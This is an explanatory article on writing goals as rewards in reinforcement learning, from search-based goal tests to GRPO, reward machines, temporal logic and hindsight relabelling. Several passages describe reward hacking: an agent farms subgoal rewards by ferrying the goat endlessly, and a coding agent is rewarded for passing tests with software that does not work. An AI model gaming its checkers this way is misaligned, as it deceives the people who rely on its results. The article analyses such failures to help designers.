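# Rewarding AI systems for reaching goals and subgoals

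## What are goals, subgoals and solution states for an AI system?

In artificial intelligence, a goal is a condition that a system's designer wants the system to bring about, such as a won game, a parcel on the right desk or a program that runs without the bug. Any situation in which the condition holds is a solution state, and a subgoal is an intermediate situation that should lead to one. Early AI programs searched for a solution and stopped once they found it. In reinforcement learning, a method for training game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, language models, the designer instead defines a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to collect more of it. Whether the system also reaches the goal depends on how well the designer defined the reward.

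### Search and the goal test

Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, described the General Problem Solver, one of the first search programs. Before it could start, someone had to give it a description of the solution state (or a test that recognises one), a vocabulary for the states in between, and a set of operators that turn one state into another. Textbooks still use almost the same scheme. artint.info's *State Spaces*, a section of an online AI textbook, lists a start state, the actions available in each state, a function that gives the state each action leads to, and a goal function, goal(s), that is true exactly when state s satisfies the goal.

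A river-crossing puzzle at least eleven centuries old illustrates states, actions and goals. A farmer must get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one of the three. Without the farmer there, the wolf will eat the goat if they are together, and the goat will eat the cabbage. A state specifies which bank each of the four is on. There are 16 states, and in 10 of them everyone is safe. In the start state, all four are on the near bank. An action is a crossing by the farmer with one passenger or none. The goal test returns "yes" only for the state with all four on the far bank.

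The states that pass the test make up the goal set, which often contains more than one state. If the farmer cared only about getting the goat across, 5 of the 10 safe states would count as solutions. The textbook's example is a delivery robot that has to bring certain parcels to certain rooms. It doesn't matter where the robot ends up, so there are many goal states.

Recognising a solution is much easier than producing one. In the river-crossing puzzle, anyone can see whether the farmer, wolf, goat and cabbage have all arrived, but the shortest solution takes seven crossings, and the hard one to find is the fourth, on which the farmer has to bring the goat back. According to *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a short summary of the theory, the program of that name used a method called means-ends analysis to divide the overall goal into subgoals and then tried to solve each of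 them. In a program of this kind, subgoals organise the search. The program gets no reward for reaching one, and it hasn't solved the problem until it reaches a state that passes the goal test.

### The same puzzle with rewards

In reinforcement learning, the decision maker is called the agent, and it usually starts without a map of the puzzle. At each step it observes the state and chooses an action, and the environment returns the next state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which may assign a probability to each available action. Each attempt is called an episode. It starts with all four on the near bank and ends when they are all across or one has been eaten.

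Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for the crossing that completes the job and 0 for every other crossing. The same goal can be expressed in other ways, such as a reward of −1 for every crossing until the end. The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every further step of delay.

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

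With γ = 0.9, the seven-crossing solution has a return of 0.9⁶ at the start, about 0.53. A farmer who wastes two crossings gets 0.9⁸, about 0.43. The shorter route is better here only because of the discount. With γ = 1, both routes would have a return of 1.

The value of a state under a policy π is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows π:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

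Under the best policy for the puzzle, each value is 0.9 raised to the number of crossings before the last one.

| Crossing | What the farmer does | On the far bank afterwards | Value of the new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | nobody | 0.53 |
| 1 | takes the goat over | goat | 0.59 |
| 2 | returns alone | goat | 0.66 |
| 3 | takes the wolf over | goat, wolf | 0.73 |
| 4 | brings the goat back | wolf | 0.81 |
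| 5 | takes the cabbage over | wolf, cabbage | 0.90 |
| 6 | returns alone | wolf, cabbage | 1.00 |
| 7 | takes the goat over | all | 0 |

The value in the last row is zero because value counts only reward still to come, and none remains once the episode is over. On the fourth crossing, the far bank loses an animal but the value goes up. A designer who measured progress by counting the animals on the far bank would have marked that crossing as a step backwards.

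The reward and the goal test are different kinds of thing, even though in this set-up the agent receives its 1 exactly when the test returns "yes". A search program can stop once it gets a "yes". artint.info treats how good the solution has to be as a separate criterion, which may accept any route, only the best one, or any within 10% of the best. A reward is a quantity, and training always favours more of it, with no level that counts as enough. A policy that solves the puzzle 99 times in 100 scores below an equally quick one that solves it 999 times in 1,000. Anything else that raises the total reward counts just as much as solving the puzzle.

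### Subgoal rewards and reward hacking

An untrained agent first finds the solution mostly by luck. A farmer who picks at random among the possible loads, including the empty boat, gets everyone across safely in 1 attempt out of 161. The other 160 attempts all end with a total reward of 0, whether the farmer lost the goat on the first crossing or on the sixth. A reward that comes only at the end, or rarely, is called a sparse reward.

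For such a small puzzle, 161 attempts take very little computation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers apply reinforcement learning to language models, points out that in reasoning problems the probability of finding a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. When a task has enough steps, the system in practice never reaches a first success.

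A dense reward comes at many steps, and an obvious way to create one is to reward subgoals, which papers on language agents also call milestones. The goat has to cross first, so suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 every time the goat lands on the far bank, on top of the 1 for finishing. A farmer acting at random now gets some reward in one attempt out of four. This gives the agent plenty to learn from, but it learns the wrong behavior. Solving the puzzle lands the goat on the far bank twice, on the first and seventh crossings, for a return of about 2.06 including the reward for finishing. Ferrying the goat back and forth forever is safe and has a return of about 5.26.

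This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward as written without doing what its designer intended. Formal definitions compare the written reward with the intended one across policies. The agent has not malfunctioned, because shuttling the goat is the right answer to the problem that the designer wrote down, and a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner. Yang and colleagues regard the problem as inherent in the remedy of adding components to the reward, since each one gives the policy one more thing to exploit. They consider a sparse reward harder to hack because it contains less to exploit.

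The goat example is also simpler than most tasks that matter, because it is always clear which bank the goat is on. Most tasks that matter need a checker, which is the test, program or model that decides in practice whether the system has reached a goal or subgoal. For language models, Yang and colleagues sort the sources of reward into fixed rules (the answer matches the key, the code passes its unit tests), models trained on labelled comparisons of outputs, and language models that act as judges. The reward depends on the checker's result, even when that result is wrong. If the goal is working software and the checker is a set of tests, an agent that passes the tests is rewarded even if the software doesn't work.

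### Language models and group-relative training

A language model fits the same scheme. The state is the prompt and the text generated so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The next state is the current one with the new token added at the end, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The model is the policy, and a complete response is an episode. Typically every token before the last earns 0, and the last token's reward depends on the checker's verdict. Yang and colleagues add that nearly all such training sets γ = 1, so a correct answer earns the same reward after a hundred tokens as after ten thousand.

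Much of this training is group-relative: it judges each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The best-known form is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) credits to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. The model answers one prompt several times, the checker gives each answer a score r, and each answer receives an "advantage":

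$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 out of 8 answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Because answers are compared with the group's average, the designer does not need to train a second model to estimate how promising each state is.

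If all eight answers score the same, every difference from the mean is zero. The formula then divides zero by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations set every advantage in the group to 0. The model therefore learns nothing from the group, even if one answer went wrong in its first line and another in its last. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), which applies the same formula to models that use external tools, calls tasks where this happens "zero-variance prompts".

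Tasks that are too easy or too hard drop out in this way. In a simplified analysis, *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that the learning signal is largest when half of the attempts succeed. In the river puzzle, eight random farmers would all fail about 95 times in 100. If each farmer succeeded half of the time, all eight would get the same score in fewer than 1 group in 100.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a "natural curriculum", since training concentrates by itself on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. The term is generous, because a task that the model always fails contributes nothing to training unless practice on other tasks happens to improve the model enough to solve it sometimes.

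One proposed repair, DAPO, detects groups with equal scores and resamples them, as *EP-GRPO* (2026) recounts. Another, from *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, drops the group average and gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1. The paper proves that applying this rule to groups where every attempt fails raises, in expectation, the probability that at least one attempt in a group succeeds. Both repairs preserve the learning signal, but neither identifies which failed attempt came closest, as partial credit would. The GRPO formula accepts any numerical score, so a designer can reward subgoals here just as in the river puzzle, with the same risk that the model learns to collect those rewards without reaching the goal, as in shuttling the goat.

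### The designer's problem

Roy (2024) points out in a doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that reinforcement learning lets designers tackle hard problems without knowing the solution, as long as they can rate solutions. The designer's skill therefore doesn't limit the system's. But the agent can also find high-scoring behaviour that the designer would have ruled out if they had thought of it. Roy observes that a reward function typically fails to capture everything its designer values. Designers write it with particular scenarios in mind, and an agent that explores a large environment ends up in others. Reward functions are also hard to correct, because designers can't easily foresee how a new term will interact with the old ones once rewards add up over time.

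The designer wants the agent to reach the goal, but training reinforces whatever behavior earns reward. The designer's intentions therefore affect the agent only to the extent that someone has written them into the reward and the checker can detect whether they are met. Each subgoal reward adds another way for the rewarded behavior to differ from the intended behavior, but on a long task it may also be the only thing that gets learning started.

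## How is a goal written as a reward, and what does each way make the agent do?

Even without subgoal rewards, a designer has to express the goal as numbers. The four common ways of doing this can lead to different behaviour when the agent has to weigh speed against the risk of failing.

### Four rewards for one journey

Suppose two routes lead to the goal. The first takes 10 steps and always reaches it. The second takes 4 steps and reaches it 80% of the time, but otherwise the agent falls into a trap on the fourth step and never gets out. Let T be the step on which the agent first enters the goal set.

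The simplest reward is 1 on arrival and 0 for everything else, after which the episode ends. The return of a successful attempt is then

$$G = \gamma^{T-1}$$

and an attempt that never arrives has a return of 0. The certain route is worth γ⁹ and the risky one 0.8γ³, which are equal when γ⁶ = 0.8, or γ ≈ 0.963. Below that value the best policy takes the risky route, and above it the certain one. The discount factor therefore acts as an exchange rate between time and risk. To avoid a 20% chance of failure, it is worth taking up to 2 extra steps if γ is 0.9, 7 if it is 0.97 and 22 if it is 0.99. A designer who picks γ only to make training run smoothly has still picked one of these rates.

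This reward also treats all failures alike, since walking into the trap and standing still forever both return 0. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in a textbook grid with one goal square and one square on fire. The instruction to reach the goal as quickly as possible doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start. The usual reward for that grid adds −1 for entering the fire. Adding the same penalty for the trap here would lower the value of the risky route to 0.6γ³ and move the switching point from 0.963 to about 0.918.

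A second way is to charge the agent 1 for every step until it arrives:

$$G = -(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

Without discounting, this is −T, so the agent minimises the expected number of steps. In the two-route example, its choice depends on what happens after a failure. If the trap ends the episode, the risky route takes 4 steps whether or not it succeeds, and the certain route takes 10, so the agent chooses the risky one. If the trap instead gives −1 per step forever, the expected penalty for the risky route is infinite and the agent chooses the certain one. Many training set-ups cut every episode off after a fixed number of steps, which limits this penalty. The agent then chooses the certain route only if the cut-off comes after step 34.

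Ending an episode has a value of its own. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a terminal state as one that the agent never leaves and in which every reward is 0. When every other step gives a reward of −1, 0 is the best reward available, and the agent can get it by failing. In the river puzzle, an episode ends when an animal eats something, so with −1 per crossing the best policy is to row off alone and let the wolf eat the goat. That gives a return of −1, while solving the puzzle gives −7. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a penalty of more than 6 for a lost passenger, or keep subtracting 1 for each crossing that the farmer no longer makes.

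If failure does go on costing forever and γ is below 1, the trouble disappears. The return is then higher exactly when the expected value of γᵀ is higher, and this quantity also decides the ranking when the reward is 1 on arrival. The two forms then agree on every pair of policies, including the switch at 0.963. (They can still differ in how easily an untrained agent learns from them.)

The third form leaves the episode running and gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in the goal set. If the agent can stay there forever, its return is γᵀ⁻¹/(1−γ), a fixed multiple of the return from the first form, so the choice again flips at 0.963. The two forms can favour different solutions when one of the solutions doesn't last. Suppose one way of balancing a pole gets it upright on step 4 but lets it fall on step 5, and another gets it upright on step 10 and keeps it there. With γ = 0.9,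 a reward of 1 on arrival favours the first (0.73 against 0.39), and a reward for every upright step favours the second (3.87 against 0.73).

The fourth form keeps the reward of 1 for reaching the goal and sets γ to 1, so the expected return equals the probability of success. The agent prefers the certain route, with a return of 1, to the risky one, with a return of 0.8, however many steps the certain route takes. Language models are usually rewarded this way. The agent has no reason to hurry, because waiting one more step never lowers the probability of eventual success, but it will never succeed if it keeps waiting forever.

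| Reward | Certain route | Risky route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival, γ = 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.58 | risky |
| 1 on arrival, γ = 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.78 | certain |
| −1 per step, γ = 1, trap ends the episode | −10 | −4 | risky |
| −1 per step, γ = 1, trap costs 1 per step up to step 100 | −10 | −23.2 | certain |
| 1 per step in the goal set, γ = 1, episode of 20 steps | 11 | 13.6 | risky |
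| 1 per step in the goal set, γ = 1, episode of 100 steps | 91 | 77.6 | certain |
| Probability of success | 1 | 0.8 | certain |

None of these answers is wrong. A courier with spare parcels may well want the risky route, but an ambulance driver probably doesn't. Each way of writing the reward adds a preference about risk that the phrase "get to the goal" leaves out.

### Goals as an input

All of these rewards have the goal built in, so a new goal means a new reward and, in principle, a new round of training. The alternative is to make the goal g an input. The agent then learns a policy π(a | s, g), which chooses an action given both the state and the goal, and the reward becomes

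$$R(s, a, s', g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' \text{ is in the goal set of } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Leslie Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) is an early treatment of this problem. The value function also takes two inputs, V(s, g), and estimates how promising state s is for goal g. Any of the four forms can be made goal-conditioned in this way. Roy applies the idea to drug discovery, where the goal describes the mix of properties a candidate molecule should have. One trained system can then propose molecules with many different trade-offs among those properties.

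The main advantage is that experience gathered for one goal can be reused for another. If the farmer tries to get everyone across but ends up with only the goat on the far bank, the attempt has failed at that goal, but it has achieved the goal of getting the goat across. The designer can relabel the attempt with that second goal and compute the reward it would have earned.

A goal-conditioned agent still has one discount factor for all its goals, so it trades time against risk at the same rate for each. With γ = 0.97, it will take up to 7 extra steps to avoid a 20% chance of failure, whether it is carrying a letter or a patient. The designer can correct this by changing γ or adding a failure penalty for particular goals, but then the goal input has to include that information too.

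### Goals that no reward on states can express

A reward on arrival can express any goal set, but some goals concern how an agent behaves along the way. Abel and colleagues asked which of these a designer can express with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They treated a task as a set of acceptable policies and asked for a reward that gives those policies, and no others, the highest value. They also considered tasks defined as rankings of policies or of whole trajectories. For each of the three kinds of task, they found cases that no Markov reward can express.

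One is the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Always going north is acceptable, and so is always going east, but a mixture of the two isn't. A smaller example shows why this fails. An agent goes back and forth between two rooms, and in each room it presses either a red or a green button. It must settle on one colour for the first room and the other colour for the second, and it doesn't matter which is which. If it presses x in the first room and y in the second, its value is

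$$V(x, y) = \frac{r_1(x) + \gamma\, r_2(y)}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the two rooms. Each room contributes its own term, whatever the agent does in the other. It follows that

$$V(\text{red}, \text{green}) + V(\text{green}, \text{red}) = V(\text{red}, \text{red}) + V(\text{green}, \text{green})$$

The two acceptable policies on the left can't both be better than the two unacceptable ones on the right. If the designer chooses rewards that make both acceptable policies optimal, the other two become optimal as well.

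Such cases also occur outside examples built to produce them. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting there were some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets aren't a sample of what people want, so we can't infer from this how often a real designer would run into the problem.

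They also show that, for a finite environment, a linear program can either find a reward that expresses the task or report that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the designer has to know the environment exactly. Even if a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in both.

### When one number is enough

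Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They start from the designer's preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the standard theory of expected utility:

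- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

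These four are enough to give every history a utility u, and the designer can then reward each step with the change in utility that it brings. That already makes the goal a sum of rewards, but the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. The fifth axiom, "temporal γ-indifference", removes this dependence. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two different futures scales the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. The utility of a history then has the familiar form of a reward plus a discounted remainder:

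$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

The discount can vary from step to step, so the result covers more than the single fixed γ used above.

The button task breaks the fifth axiom. After a red button the better future starts with green, and after a green button it starts with red. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a preference but can't reverse it. Abel and colleagues had found a second kind of inexpressible task, which accepts one policy and rejects another although the two differ only in a state that neither visits. Bowling and colleagues exclude this kind by assumption, since they compare policies by the histories those policies produce. I doubt a designer would lose anything by this, unless the agent might one day reach that state.

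Goals with a hard limit can break other axioms. Suppose the designer wants the shortest possible journey with at most a 10% chance of the trap. Always taking the risky route exceeds the limit, and the certain route is slow. The best policy chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, which brings the risk to exactly 10% and the average length to 7 steps. No single reward can make the coin toss better than both routes, because its expected return is halfway between theirs. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity.

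Completeness is the axiom designers are most likely to violate in practice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose parts can't be compared or measured on a common scale. A designer who can't say how many minutes of delay are worth one injury must still choose a number or accept the one implied by γ. One alternative is to use several rewards side by side. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some set of such rewards can always characterise a given set of deterministic policies, but it provides no algorithm for checking whether particular rewards do.

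### Rewards with a memory

When a goal fails only the fifth axiom, the designer can repair it more simply by adding the relevant part of the history to the state. If the state in the button task includes the last button pressed, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the next button pressed has a different colour.

Ordered subgoals, such as "A, then B, never C", need the same treatment. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee (A) and bring it to an office (B) without stepping on decorations (C). The reward for being in the office can't depend on the robot's position alone, because arriving without coffee should earn nothing.

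Their solution, which they first proposed in 2018, is a reward machine. It has a small set of memory states, rules for moving between them, and a reward for each move. A separate labelling function identifies which events occur at each step in the environment. For the coffee task, two memory states and an end state are enough.

| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
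| no coffee yet | decoration | end | 0 |
| no coffee yet | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| no coffee yet | anything else, including the office | no coffee yet | 0 |
| has coffee | decoration | end | 0 |
| has coffee | office | end | 1 |
| has coffee | anything else | has coffee | 0 |

A robot that passes through the office on its way to the coffee machine gets no reward and stays in the first memory state. Picking up the coffee moves it to the second state, also without a reward. When it returns to the office, it gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. The robot sees both its position and the memory state, so it can learn to walk one way along a corridor without coffee and the other way with it. A map of 100 squares gives 200 combinations of position and memory state. The reward is Markov again over these combinations, so any ordinary learning algorithm will work.

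The "never" in this machine is not absolute. A robot that breaks a decoration loses only the reward it would have earned, like the traveller who falls into the trap. With γ = 0.9, a shortcut that saves six steps is the better choice even if it has a 20% chance of breaking something. A designer who wants the robot never to break a decoration has to add a penalty large enough to outweigh any time saved, or impose a separate constraint.

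Because the agent can read the machine's rules, it can also learn faster. After each step, it can work out what would have happened in every other memory state, a method Toro Icarte and colleagues call counterfactual experiences. A robot that walks into the office without coffee learns that it gets no reward, and that it would have received a reward of 1 with coffee. In grid experiments, this method learned much faster than standard learning on the same combined states. Toro Icarte and colleagues also prove that it converges to an optimal policy in the tabular case.

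A second method trains a separate policy for each move between memory states and gives that policy alone a bonus, called a pseudo-reward, when it makes the move. This method often learned faster at first but settled on worse behaviour, because each policy completes its own subgoal as quickly as possible without regard to what comes next. For example, the coffee policy goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another one is closer to the office. In a simulated task where a robot ran back and forth between two points, this method completed about 6 laps per episode and the counterfactual method completed 9, because only the counterfactual method learned to slow down before turning. The method with separate policies did best on a long one-way run, where there was no turn to prepare for.

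A reward machine has a fixed number of memory states, so it can express only histories that a regular expression can describe. It can require three deliveries, with one memory state for each, but it can't keep an unlimited count. It also depends entirely on the labelling function, so if a sensor reports "coffee" when the robot picks up an empty cup, the machine still moves to its next state.

### What temporal logic promises and what an agent can learn

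Writing out a machine by hand becomes tedious for complicated tasks. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers first used to specify how computer systems should behave, is more compact. F means "eventually" and G means "always", so the coffee task becomes

$$F(A \wedge F B) \wedge G \neg C$$

or, in words, "eventually A and after that eventually B, and always not C". This is slightly stricter than the machine above, which stops watching the decorations once the coffee has arrived. The agent's objective is to maximise the probability that the formula comes true, with no discount. For the single goal "F goal", this is the fourth of the rewards for the two-route journey.

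Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that for some formulas, no algorithm for this objective can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability within a number of steps that the designer can bound in advance without knowing how the environment behaves. Such an algorithm exists only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula is true. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the trap" don't.

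Their argument uses two environments that look almost identical. In both, the agent waits in a starting state and has two actions. One action leads to the goal with a small probability p per step, the other leads to a permanent trap with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The two environments differ only in which action is which. Until the agent has seen one of these rare moves it can only guess, and half of its guesses will be wrong. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − δ it needs at least

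$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

steps. For 90% confidence that is about 1,600 steps if p is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no finite number of steps is enough for every case. When Yang, Littman and Carbin ran existing algorithms on these environments, the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell, as the theorem predicts.

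Discounting avoids this result by making a distant reward worth very little. With γ = 0.99 and p at one in a million, even the best policy has a value of only about 0.0001. An agent that always picks the wrong action is certain to end in the trap, but it counts as nearly optimal because its value is within 0.0001 of the optimum.

Another way around the theorem is for the designer to accept the best guarantee that the available data allow, though it may be worthless. The designer can also supply a lower bound on the environment's transition probabilities, if one is known. Setting a deadline works too, but its length then determines which of the two routes is best. The certain route is best if the deadline is 10 steps or more, while only the risky route has any chance of success if it is 4 to 9 steps.

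## Why reward subgoals at all?

Designers add subgoal rewards because learning from a reward at the goal alone can take impractically long. The agent first has to reach the goal by luck, then work out which of its earlier actions helped. Subgoal rewards make both steps easier, but so do other methods, some of which leave the goal reward unchanged.

### Reaching the goal by luck

Suppose a task consists of ten choices, and each choice has four options, only one of which is right. The agent earns 1 if all ten choices are right and 0 otherwise. If it chooses at random, it succeeds on average once in 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million, attempts.

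Now add a reward halfway, for getting the first five choices right. A random agent earns this reward about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts. Once it has learned to repeat those five choices, it needs about 1,024 more attempts to find the other five. The total is 2,048, which is 512 times fewer than before. In general, if a task has L choices with b options each, and m evenly spaced rewards including the one at the end, the number of attempts is about

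$$N = m\, b^{L/m}$$

The ten-choice task takes about 80 attempts with five rewards and about 40 with ten. The first subgoal saves more than a million attempts, while the next eight together save about two thousand.

The formula assumes that the agent learns each stretch from a single success and never makes a mistake on it afterwards. An agent that repeats the first half correctly only 90% of the time needs about 1,140 attempts for the second half instead of 1,024, which is a small difference. The assumption that the designer knows what a halfway point looks like matters much more. If the designer rewards the wrong five choices, the agent will learn those, and once its policy has settled on them, it will never reach the goal.

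### Deciding which actions to credit

*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) called the second difficulty the credit-assignment problem. A chess program receives a win or loss as feedback, but a vast number of decisions contributed to that result. If there were a million decisions, the program could give each one a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this would work only if the decisions were largely independent of each other, and that machines with such decisions were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

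One of Minsky's examples was a machine Friedberg built to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. Whenever a program worked, the machine reinforced each of its instructions separately. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky blamed the way it assigned credit. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so the credit should go to groups of instructions that do a job together.

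He agreed with a remedy from Allen Newell, one of the creators of the General Problem Solver. Newell proposed dividing the problem into goals and subgoals, reinforcing the subgoals when the agent achieves the goal above them, and inhibiting them when it doesn't. Under this rule, the farmer who ferries the goat back and forth forever would get no credit. But an agent that has never reached the goal gets no credit either, so the rule helps much more with assigning credit than with finding the goal.

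Many modern methods assign credit to earlier actions by updating estimates of value. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2024) compares several of them using the same episode of random moves on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with a reward of 1 at the goal. The simplest method changed the value of only the last action before the goal. A version that kept a fading record of recent actions also changed the values of actions leading up to it. When the agent also had estimates of how promising each hallway was, every action in the episode received feedback, positive or negative depending on whether it made progress towards the goal. The comparison somewhat favours subgoals, because Lo and colleagues had trained the models for getting to each hallway in advance.

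### Changing the goal reward or the starting estimates

Relying on luck is slow partly because of how the agent learns, and that part of the delay can be removed without subgoals. Suppose that in the ten-choice task a wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. The agent keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state, and all the estimates start at 0. It always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random.

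With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, every estimate stays at 0 until the agent first reaches the goal. The agent has no record of what it has tried, so it wanders at random and takes about 1.4 million steps on average to get there. If every step instead gives a reward of −1, trying an action lowers its estimate, and the agent turns to actions it has tried less. Without discounting, no estimate can fall below the action's true value, which is at worst −11 here. This limits how long wrong actions can look as good as right ones. With the 40 actions in this task, the agent reaches the goal within 418 steps, however it breaks ties.

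Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result that changing the reward or the starting estimates is enough to keep agents without prior knowledge from needing exponentially many steps. Earlier work had concluded that this required additions to the learning method. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, gives the bounds for Q-learning, the table-based method in the example. With a reward only at the goal and estimates that start at 0, the average number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of states n. With a penalty of 1 per step, the worst case grows only as n³.

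No other method that starts without a map can improve on that rate in the worst case. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) describes a state space of n states in which any such method can need (n³ − n)/6 steps if it is unlucky with ties, or 35,990 steps for 60 states.

The designer can even keep the reward of 1 at the goal and start the estimates at 1 instead of 0. When the agent first tries an action that doesn't reach the goal, that action's estimate drops from 1 to γ, so untried actions again have higher estimates. Koenig proves that this, too, avoids the exponential search time. The reward is as sparse as before, but the agent can now distinguish tried actions from untried ones.

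These bounds assume that the number of states is finite, the agent always knows which state it is in, each action always has the same effect, and the goal remains reachable. They also count only the steps until the agent first reaches the goal, which may be long before it knows the shortest route. For a language model, n is too large for a bound of n³ to be useful. The model's state is all the text so far, so different sequences of choices lead to different states, and ten choices with four options each already produce about 1.4 million states.

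Where the bounds do apply, subgoal rewards can be worse than a plain step penalty. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, tested Q-learning on a chain of 60 states, with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95. With a reward only at the goal, the value of the right action exceeded that of the wrong one by as little as 0.0024. A penalty of 1 per step increased this gap to 0.0485, and the agent learned faster. They then made every third state a subgoal. When all 19 subgoals had the same reward of −0.7, against −1 for ordinary states and +1 for the goal, the agent learned more slowly than it did without subgoal rewards. When subgoals closer to the goal had higher rewards, it learned faster.

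Sowerby and colleagues explain the difference by how far ahead the agent has to look. With equal rewards, γ had to be about 0.95 for the right policy to be best, which corresponds to looking roughly 20 steps ahead. With rising rewards, 0.82 was enough, or about 6 steps. This result comes from one method on one very simple chain, but it shows that a subgoal reward can slow learning even when the subgoal lies directly on the way to the goal.

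### Relabelling failed attempts

In 2017, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues turned the relabelling of failed attempts into a general training method, *Hindsight Experience Replay*, for agents that take the goal as an input. The method stores each attempt and trains the agent on it several times, once with the original goal and again with goals the attempt happened to reach.

For example, a robot starts on square 0 of a corridor and has to get to square 9. It makes five moves and ends on square 3. Every move earned 0 under the original goal, but if square 3 is treated as the goal, the last move earns 1.

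| Move | From | To | Reward if the goal is 9 | Reward if the goal is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can now learn that moving right from square 2 is good when the goal is square 3. If γ is 0.9, the attempt has a return of 0.66 for this goal, compared with 0.81 for walking there directly, so the agent can also learn that stepping back wasted time. Because one neural network handles all the goals, the agent will also tend to move right when the goal is square 4 or 5. Its next attempts get further along the corridor and provide new goals for relabelling, until some reach square 9.

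Relabelling produces subgoals without anyone having to choose them. The robot gets no extra reward for passing square 3 on its way to square 9, so it has no reason to linger there. The designer has to provide a checker that can score an attempt against any goal, not just the one the agent was given.

The 2017 experiments used a simulated robot arm on three tasks that were hard for learning algorithms at the time: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target out of reach, and picking up a box and placing it somewhere. With a sparse reward, a standard algorithm failed at all three, but it learned them with relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After they retrained it in simulation with noise added to its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5.

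Hindsight Experience Replay also tested rewarding the arm for getting the object closer to the target. With this denser reward, the algorithm failed at all three tasks, with or without relabelling. One explanation the paper offers is that a clumsy agent often pushes the box the wrong way at first, loses reward, and may learn not to touch the box at all.

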